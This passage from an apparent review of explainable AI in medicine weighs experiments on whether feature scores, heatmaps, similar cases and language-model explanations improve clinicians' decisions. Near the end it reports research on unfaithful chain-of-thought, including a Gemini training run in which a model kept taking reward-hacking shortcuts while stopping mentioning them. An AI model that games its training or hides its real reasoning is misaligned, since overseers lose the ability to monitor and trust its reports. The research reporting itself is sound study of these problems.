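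Needs also differ by role. In the HIV clinic, the staff who prescribe treatment were more sceptical of AI and more interested in exactly which variables drove a prediction. Support and coordination staff tended to trust it more, sometimes without giving detailed reasons. Even those who wanted explanations disagreed about how detailed the explanations should be.

In Wu and colleagues' study, the most common reason for wanting an explanation was disagreement with the AI. One participant said they would click on the explanation if the system rated a patient high risk and their own impression was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the two matched.

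Clinicians who open the explanation only when they disagree with the model save time, but they won't catch errors that they and the model share. Suppose the doctor on the invented ward already suspects sepsis because of the same high lactate. The alert agrees, so the doctor doesn't open the explanation or see that the blood was drawn just after a seizure. A psychologist in Kelly and colleagues' study recognised this danger after coming to trust the model because it agreed with them: "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Facts that could overturn a recommendation should therefore be visible without a click, while the account of how the model works can stay behind one.

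### Stated needs and actual judgement

Interviews are good for finding faults that developers overlook, such as the numbered visits in the HIV mock-up. In the Danish prototype, a bar chart placed questionnaires with different maximum scores side by side, which made some conditions look worse than others. One psychologist noticed this immediately. Interviews also show how clinicians use information, which helps researchers decide what to test.

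The participants are seldom typical, though. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and interviewed the eight who accepted, all from academic or specialist centres. The researchers found candidates through their own networks and LinkedIn, and people who agree to talk about AI for an hour are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

A bigger problem is that people can't reliably report whether an explanation improves their decisions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora et al., 2025) recorded both clinicians' preferences and their agreement with the AI. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, each assessed ten real COVID-19 patients. A model had predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. The clinicians saw each patient's data and three kinds of explanation: SHAP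 scores, a decision tree produced by a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, a type of model that people can inspect directly.

Clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how far they agreed that it was intuitively understandable and that it "helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand". The researchers called the second quality actionability. SHAP scored highest on both and was the overall favourite. Infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their assessments. Emergency doctors were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Clinicians often gave the same explanation different scores, so a hospital should be wary of choosing one format because clinicians prefer it.

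The researchers had deliberately picked five right and five wrong predictions for each clinician. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they agreed with every right one, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones (36 out of every 50) while rating how well the explanations helped them decide.

Overreliance may not fully explain this result. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and some of those cases were probably borderline. Each clinician also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built trust before the errors began. Nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused the agreement. But it does show that a favourable rating for actionability doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch errors.

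Agreement with the AI tended to rise with years of experience, which casts some doubt on the idea that senior clinicians need less help in judging its output. The two clinicians who described themselves as sceptical of AI still agreed with 90% of the predictions. With only ten participants, neither pattern is firm, but a clinician's stated attitude to AI is clearly a weak guide to what they will accept.

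Clinicians can also come to trust a model without any evidence that it is accurate. The psychologists in Kelly and colleagues' study said they trusted the model before they had seen how well it performed, because its reasons resembled their own. One said they didn't know how reliable it was but thought it would improve on the current system. The model had done fairly well in testing, but the psychologists might have trusted a worse one just as much if it had shown the same plots and equally familiar reasons, and they could not have told from the screen that it was worse.

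Clinicians also find advice more credible when it appears to come from a human, according to preliminary results (2026) in *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems*. The paper describes an unfinished vignette experiment that varies the adviser's stated confidence and whether the advice comes from a human expert, a rule-based system or generative AI.

Clinicians can also come to trust an AI more without getting better at judging its advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a prototype for drawing up nursing rotas. Several participants said that explanations increased their trust in the AI. One felt a little more confident by the third use, and another trusted the system without reservation. These comments don't show whether the participants could tell good advice from bad.

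Bergomi and colleagues recommend recording each clinician's decision before and after every explanation to find out whether explanations change decisions. Researchers would also need a prediction-only arm, because clinicians might accept just as many wrong predictions without an explanation.

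## Experiments with feature scores, heatmaps and similar cases

The study in Pavia had no prediction-only condition, in which clinicians see the AI's output without an explanation. Most experiments with such a condition have used medical images. They usually find that the prediction improves accuracy and that adding an explanation makes little further difference.

### Isolating the effect of an explanation

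An experiment on brain tumours shows why studies of AI explanations should also test the prediction alone. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction alone accounts for 5.2 points of the six-point gain. The remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. A comparison of only the first and last figures would have credited the whole gain to AI with explanations. When the heatmap led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

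The neurosurgeons went through all three conditions in order. This design needs fewer people because it compares each surgeon with themselves, but some of the gain in the last stage could come from practice. Randomly assigning clinicians to see the prediction with or without an explanation removes that problem, but it takes many more participants because clinicians differ so much in skill.

A good experiment also includes advice the researchers know is wrong, and reports those cases separately. Otherwise, if the AI is usually right, an explanation that only makes clinicians follow its advice more often will look helpful. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and only 13 of those studies analysed right and wrong advice separately.

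Researchers can also test whether the content of an explanation matters. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, doctors chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the AI's dose and an explanation. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without telling the doctors, so that each factor was shown with another factor's contribution. If doctors benefit as much from a shuffled explanation as from a real one, the benefit can't come from its content. The hotel review experiment with randomly highlighted words used the same idea.

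### Heatmaps and a biased model

An explanation would be most valuable when it reveals an error in the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

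The participants first saw two cases without AI, and their accuracy on these was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had systematically biased. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

| Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
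| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only predictions (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The best estimate is therefore that heatmaps prevented about a fifth of the damage, but the data are also compatible with no protection, or with protection against more than half of it. Jabbour and colleagues note that recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations to mitigate model errors, but these results give that policy little support.

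The table also shows that bad predictions hurt clinicians' performance much more than good ones helped it. At these rates, the AI without heatmaps would do more harm than good once about one prediction in five came from the biased model (0.8 × 2.9 is roughly 0.2 × 11.3). The participants were generalists, and a radiologist might have been quicker to notice a heatmap highlighting the wrong part of an X-ray.

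In a 2023 experiment by Ud Din and colleagues, however, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions on mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced their overreliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn the explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't explain the result. In a 2025 experiment, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, up to maps of the tumour's location with confidence scores. They found the detailed versions harder to understand than the AI's plain output, and were less accurate with them.

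### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model but not what the model found there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tried to fix this in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023). Fourteen dermatologists marked recognised signs of melanoma and of ordinary moles on 3,611 magnified skin images, and the researchers trained an AI to find those signs. The AI diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two signs of melanoma, and it names and outlines each sign it detects. A dermatologist can check the outlined area for the sign. This comes much closer than a heatmap to the verifiable explanations that Fok and Weld recommend.

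The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images in three phases: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and an explanation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the clinicians' accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles. It rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, but this second increase was not statistically significant. Between the last two phases, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Even with the explanation, the clinicians scored well below the AI's own balanced accuracy of 81%.

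Clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses rose significantly with the explanation. Like the Danish psychologists, they trusted the system more when its reasons overlapped with their own. Agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. In cases where the AI was wrong, it rose from 63% to 67.9%, though that increase could be due to chance. Since agreement with wrong advice rose by more than the average, agreement with right advice must have risen by less. One would expect this if the explanations made clinicians more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad.

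Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique that produces these images, gained slightly more from the explanation. Those who rarely used dermoscopy were most accurate with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanation was added. The correlation was weak (0.2), but it counts against the suggestion from the Australian interviews that junior clinicians need the most detailed explanations.

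A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did report that explanations of this kind improved accuracy. Explanations that name a visible sign and point to it therefore remain promising for skin images. It is less clear how they would help with sepsis, which can't be identified from an outlined area of an image.

### Better-placed confidence, similar decisions

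In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), Sümer, Huber and colleagues asked 31 medical geneticists to look at 18 photographs of children's faces and choose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected" for each. The geneticists answered once unaided and again after seeing the AI's output. Eighteen of them saw only the probability of each syndrome. The other 13 also saw a heatmap and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced the model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI misclassified a third of them.

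| Change after seeing the AI's output | Probabilities only | Probabilities and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100, AI right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Correct answers per 100, AI wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Average confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Average confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The explanations did not protect the geneticists from wrong predictions. Both groups lost about 21 correct answers per 100 when the AI was wrong. The explanation group gained a little less when the AI was right, but that difference was not statistically significant.

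The results for confidence were more hopeful. With explanations, the geneticists' confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong, so they may have sensed a problem even when they followed the wrong prediction. In a clinic, a doctor with doubts can order a genetic test or ask a colleague, but participants in the experiment could do neither. There were only 31 participants, so the difference in confidence needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

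The overall results depend heavily on how often the researchers made the AI wrong. Across all 18 photographs, the AI's probabilities alone improved the score by only 5.6 correct answers per 100. If the AI had been wrong one time in ten instead of one in three, and right and wrong advice had each had the same effect, the gain would have been 15. A hospital should therefore weight the separate results for right and wrong advice by its own model's error rate, instead of relying on an experiment's overall average.

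### Prototypes and similar cases

Similar past cases appeal more naturally to clinicians, who often reason by comparing patients. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this approach with a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound scan. The model compares the new scan with prototypes, which are parts of training images. The explanation is, in effect, that the scan looks like an earlier one of a 30-week fetus.

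Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor each assessed 65 images in all three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. However, the researchers used a test meant for separate groups even though the same ten people took part in every stage, and this mismatch makes a modest improvement harder to detect.

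Individual participants varied widely around this average. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and others less accurate, and the researchers could not predict which from anything they knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI.

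Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved (a correlation of 0.74), so clinicians might be able to judge for themselves whether an explanation helps. But the study had only ten participants, and an earlier prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, which Nicolson and colleagues cite, found no link between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. It would therefore be unwise for a hospital to rely on clinicians' own assessments, for example by letting them choose whether to turn explanations off.

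The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to follow it more closely. Nicolson and colleagues counted a decision as appropriate if the participant relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not rely on it when it was further away. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not significant. In the last stage, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance.

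The explanations did not raise trust either, and participants ended the study less willing to use such algorithms in their own practice. Some seem to have been put off because the prototypes did not match how they estimated age themselves. Sonographers also normally take measurements rather than estimate age by eye, so the study is a better guide to how people react to prototypes than to how well prototypes would work in an antenatal clinic.

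Showing physicians a whole image for comparison can be less helpful than marking the abnormality. One experiment in Jackson and colleagues' review gave 220 physicians eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some participants saw a box around the abnormality, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians with the box made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those with the comparison image. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, with no clear difference between the groups.

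The box was quicker to use than the comparison image and led physicians to adopt the AI's answer sooner, whether the answer was right or wrong. This may be because a typical X-ray of pneumonia shows what pneumonia looks like, but the physician still has to find it in the patient's image. Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation with the advice, so the experiment can show that a box works better than a comparison image when the AI is right, but not that either works better than the prediction alone.

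Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about similar cases and other examples than about heatmaps. In one experiment they describe, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases, and did not become complacent. They give most weight to an experiment with 118 participants, in which altered images showing what would have changed the AI's answer produced more trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heatmap. However, those participants were not medical experts, and greater trust and satisfaction do not show that people became more accurate. Their preference for examples is plausible, because comparing cases takes more thought than looking at a coloured area, but the evidence for it comes from few clinicians.

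### Feature scores and clinical reasons

Most of these experiments concern images, but feature scores are more common with laboratory results and other records, as in the invented sepsis case. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) directly compared SHAP feature scores with a prediction alone. Its participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They decided what to order for written cases, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The recommendation came in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and an explanation in clinical terms. The researchers varied the sequence to cancel out practice effects.

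Clinicians were more likely to accept the recommendation when it came with the clinical explanation than when it came in either of the other forms. Those who accepted more also reported more trust and satisfaction and found the system more usable. The study is good evidence that clinicians prefer medical reasons to a chart of scores, as they also say in interviews.

The study's main outcome was acceptance, so it does not show that doctors ordered blood more appropriately. A developer who wants doctors to use a product will welcome higher acceptance, but it benefits patients only if the recommendation is right. In the sepsis case, a clinical reason would probably persuade more doctors than "+5, +4" but still not alert them to the seizure.

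In a 2021 study of antidepressant selection, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians made worse choices when the model was wrong and its prediction came with an explanation. The blood products study would therefore have been far more informative if it had separated acceptance of good recommendations from acceptance of bad ones.

### The size of the added benefit

Subtracting the prediction-only result from the result with an explanation gives a rough idea of what explanations add:

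| Experiment | Clinicians | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 457 | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 457 | +2.3 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 | +0.9 points |
| Glioma grading, in Ud Din and colleagues | 35 | +0.8 points |
| Sümer and colleagues | 31 | −2.5 points |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Average error 1.4 days smaller |

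None of these differences was statistically significant where the researchers reported a test. Explanations may still help, because all but one of the estimates are positive and a true benefit of a point or two would be hard to detect in experiments of this size. One extra correct diagnosis per hundred patients would be worth having if explanations had no drawbacks, but they take time to read, and in the melanoma experiment agreement with the AI's mistakes also appeared to rise.

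The predictions themselves helped much more, adding about six points for melanoma and five for gliomas, and cutting the error in fetal age by a third. On this evidence, a hospital choosing between a more accurate model and a better explained one should usually take the more accurate model.

### Why two reviews disagree

Two reviews differ widely on how often explanations improve clinicians' decisions. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations helped in five (38%), made no difference in six and did harm in two. Ud Din and colleagues, who covered only medical imaging, classified the effect on decisions as positive in 23 of 34 studies (68%) and the effect on trust or confidence as positive in 24 of 33.

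The choice of comparison explains part of the gap. Ud Din and colleagues accept either AI without an explanation or no AI as the baseline. They count the glioma experiment as positive, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, even though they say elsewhere that the heatmap added nothing significant to the prediction. Jackson and colleagues list the same experiment among those that found no effect.

The two reviews' shares would match only if about ten of the 23 positive studies were reclassified, not just one. The published totals combine both kinds of baseline, so they don't show how many would be. Other differences probably matter too. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, while 33 of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' imaging review had ten or fewer. Small studies often produce exaggerated results, and journals are more likely to publish the favourable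 ones. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of their studies as at high risk of bias and only eight as at low risk. They also counted some studies that measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, which can rise without decisions improving.

When they consider only the more rigorous studies, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps and similar explanations improve clinicians' opinion of the AI but rarely improve their diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues take much the same view.

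Even five successes out of 13 may overstate the benefit of explanations. One of the five, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have appeared to work. Another, the experiment with 220 physicians, had no prediction-only arm. A third, by Gaube and colleagues, found that doctors who were not radiologists benefited from correct explained advice on chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* notes that earlier research had found explanations could increase reliance on X-ray advice even when it was incorrect. Jackson and colleagues report that in a fourth, by Senoner and colleagues, explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

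The two harmful results came from experiments on skin cancer and on optometrists who received ambiguous AI outputs. In the optometry study, the AI was wrong often enough, and the optometrists trusted it enough, that they could perform worse with it than without it.

The reviews also differ on trust. Explanations increased trust in only four of the ten studies that Jackson and colleagues found, decreased it in three and made no difference in three. Two of the decreases occurred when the AI explained wrong advice. Trust should fall in that situation, so those decreases should not be counted as failures.

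Researchers have asked whether clinicians trust explained AI far more often than whether explanations help them reject its errors. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested error rejection. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, had mixed results in one and had no effect in one.

### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

Meta-analyses, which pool results statistically, have looked more broadly at how well people and AI work together in all fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined 370 effect sizes, each measuring one comparison (a single experiment can supply several). People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

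An automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), reached a similar result with 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer above about 70% of those working unaided. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

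These averages combine medicine with many other fields, and AI with and without explanations, and the underlying results vary greatly. But they confirm a pattern in the clinical experiments, where dermatologists and sonographers improved with AI but still performed worse than the model they were using, and explanations did not close the gap. The clinicians could in principle have outperformed the model by correcting its mistakes, but neither prototypes nor outlined signs reliably helped them recognize when it was wrong.

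The comparison with AI alone does not justify removing the clinician. In these experiments, the image contained everything the model needed, and the question had one correct answer. The ward doctor in the sepsis case knows about a seizure that the model has no input for, and no reader study with a fixed set of images can measure the value of that knowledge.

### What written cases cannot show

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Most of the others were surveys or laboratory simulations. Of the 45, 36 concerned diagnosis, and in 12 the researchers made up the AI's advice. Comparisons within such an experiment can still be fair, because everyone sees the same cases, but it is hard to tell whether an effect would be the same size in a hospital.

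Busy doctors may follow predictions more, and read explanations less, than the participants in most experiments did. The sonographers spent an average of less than 20 seconds on each image, but nobody was waiting for them elsewhere. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made physicians less accurate when they worked alone, but when they had AI, they relied on it enough to make up the loss.

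Experiments with written cases also leave out liability, since a wrong answer harms no patient and leads to no lawsuit. On the ward, a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may have to defend that decision to a family or a court. This could make doctors check the alert more carefully, but it could also make them prescribe antibiotics just to be safe. An experiment without these consequences can't show which effect is stronger.

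Participants also cannot see or examine the patient. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* points out that in real life a clinician would notice signs of distress, changes in the skin or unusual responses, and would examine the patient. An experiment based on the invented sepsis case would include the seizure only if the researchers thought to write it in. If they didn't, participants could not discover that the lactate was misleading, and the experiment would underestimate how often doctors catch the model's errors.

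In almost all of these experiments, clinicians were using the AI for the first time. Only one of the 45 studies followed clinicians' decisions with AI over time, for two weeks, and none told clinicians how well they were doing with it. On a ward, a doctor finds out within days whether many of the flagged patients had sepsis, and may learn after a few months that alerts following a seizure are usually false. Explanations might speed up that learning by showing that lactate had triggered each false alert, or doctors might stop reading them after the first week.

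## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Clinicians often prefer sentences to charts, and a large language model can write them. For the invented sepsis patient, it might turn the four feature scores into a short note that sounds like a colleague's. But a language model can give good reasons for an answer without describing the computation that produced it, so the same note could accompany a recommendation that the model reached in a very different way.

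### Written reasons and the computation behind them

In some systems, one model makes the prediction and a separate language model writes the reasons for it. The language model has no access to the first model's computation, so it can only write what would make the prediction reasonable.

In other systems, one language model writes both the answer and the reasons for it. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text before it. Reasoning steps written before the answer can therefore affect it, but reasons written after it can't.

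Researchers call written reasons faithful if they match the computation that produced the answer. They usually test this by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the question. Models often gave the answer the hint suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

In another test, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked commercial models to answer 100 medical exam questions and explain their steps. It then blanked out one step at a time, reran the model, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed. For the sepsis patient, this would mean blanking out the sentence about lactate and checking whether the model still recommended antibiotics.

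*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applied a removal test to clinical decision support. Only 19.2% of the symptoms that models cited affected the answer. The share was highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%. In one case, the answer depended on heart defects, an underactive parathyroid gland and DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The model had also cited congenital malformations and the mother's substance use, neither of which affected the answer.

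These percentages probably understate how much the cited findings mattered. If a high lactate and fast breathing are each enough for the model to recommend antibiotics, removing either one won't change the recommendation, even though the model may have used both. Still, a doctor can't treat the reasons in an explanation as a list of what the answer depended on. The paper recommends treating them as hypotheses about the model's reasoning, and warns that neither accuracy nor fluency guarantees that they are true.

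*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research that found written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs the steps to get the answer right, as it might in a long dose calculation. In other cases, a model may keep writing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well in training without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while the language associated with them fell by 61%. The share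 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably did cause the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any production model. But a developer could make the same mistake with a clinical model, such as by penalising it for mentioning a patient's insurance. The model might then still use the insurance status without mentioning it.

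Hospitals can't easily find out how faithful a product's explanations are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap and found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with what was happening inside the model.

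Unfaithful reasons can still help a doctor who can check them against the chart. They can also persuade a reader who can't.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written explanations on clinicians and lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the research on 4 August 2026. The detailed figures here come from the preprint. They agree with the rounded figures for lay people that the lead author gives in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article.

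In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The predictions came from a separate image classifier, so GPT-4V's explanations could not be reports of how the classifier had reached them.

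With AI, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points:

| What lay people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

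Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures also show how much more often people agreed with the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised agreement by 4.8 points when the advice was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The explanations made people easier to persuade without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

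The extra harm from wrong advice was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the differences in overall accuracy between the four displays were not significant. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3).

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people did better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heatmap or poorly matched images, which suggests that the quality of the reasons mattered little to them. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

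GPT-4V rarely described signs that weren't in the image. More often, it applied loose criteria to ambiguous features. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by correctly pointing out that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, but a lay person has no way of knowing how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

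When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. The geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' experiment at least became less confident when an explanation accompanied a wrong prediction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its explanations sound especially confident, so more cautiously worded explanations might do less harm.

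### Physicians and medical students

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions, without patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it somewhere in their list in 16.1%.

The AI was right about 79% of the time, and it raised the first figure by 21.5 points and the second by 43.5. Many physicians evidently added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first, which is a reasonable way to treat advice from an unfamiliar source. A yes-or-no task would not have revealed this behavior.

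Physicians gained the most from the prediction alone, at 25.8 points, and the least from written explanations, at 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The results gave no sign that written explanations made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. Zewe's summary that clinicians performed best with only a prediction is true of the physicians in this sample, but it may not hold for others.

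Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, arguing that lay people use an explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to test a belief they already have. That may be right, but the physicians' accuracy also had little room to fall, because they got only one case in nine right to begin with, whereas the lay people started at nearly 70%.

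The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is better evidence for the value of experience than the one with lay people, who had an easier task.

The study's measure of deference exaggerates the contrast, however. It classifies people as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. A student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but typed a different wrong one would therefore count as deferential. Students who know less dermatology will make this error more often, even if they are just as willing to disagree with the AI. The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential physicians were the least accurate without AI.

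Written explanations had one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). The match also held up when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made it worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and thought harder as a result, though the experiment didn't test this. If the benefit is real, it could help in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can seek more evidence.

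### Deciding before or after the AI

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In both experiments, some participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the output and decided again. The others saw the output from the start, then reconsidered after it had disappeared from the screen. By the second decision, both groups had received the same information.

Final accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI came first. It differed by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. But more participants were deferential when the AI came first. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by 8.4 points on average, which was not significant after adjusting for other factors. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group with written explanations.

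The preprint also reports that participants who saw the AI's output first did worse when the AI was wrong. If overall accuracy didn't change, they must have made up the loss on images where the AI was right, which is the usual trade-off when advice is persuasive.

Xu and colleagues conclude that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is a sensible precaution for reading images, although the evidence for it depends on their flawed measure of deference. It is harder to apply to a sepsis alert, which is meant to flag a patient nobody has assessed yet. The doctor could still examine the patient before reading the alert's written reasons.

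### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

The results of a second large experiment were much more favourable to written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and each included a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses as free text.

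The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis explained step by step.

| GPT-4's output | How often its diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
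|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations also scored 7.2 points higher than those with short answers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). (The ranges in the last column arise because the researchers counted cases separately according to whether GPT-4's explanation was right.)

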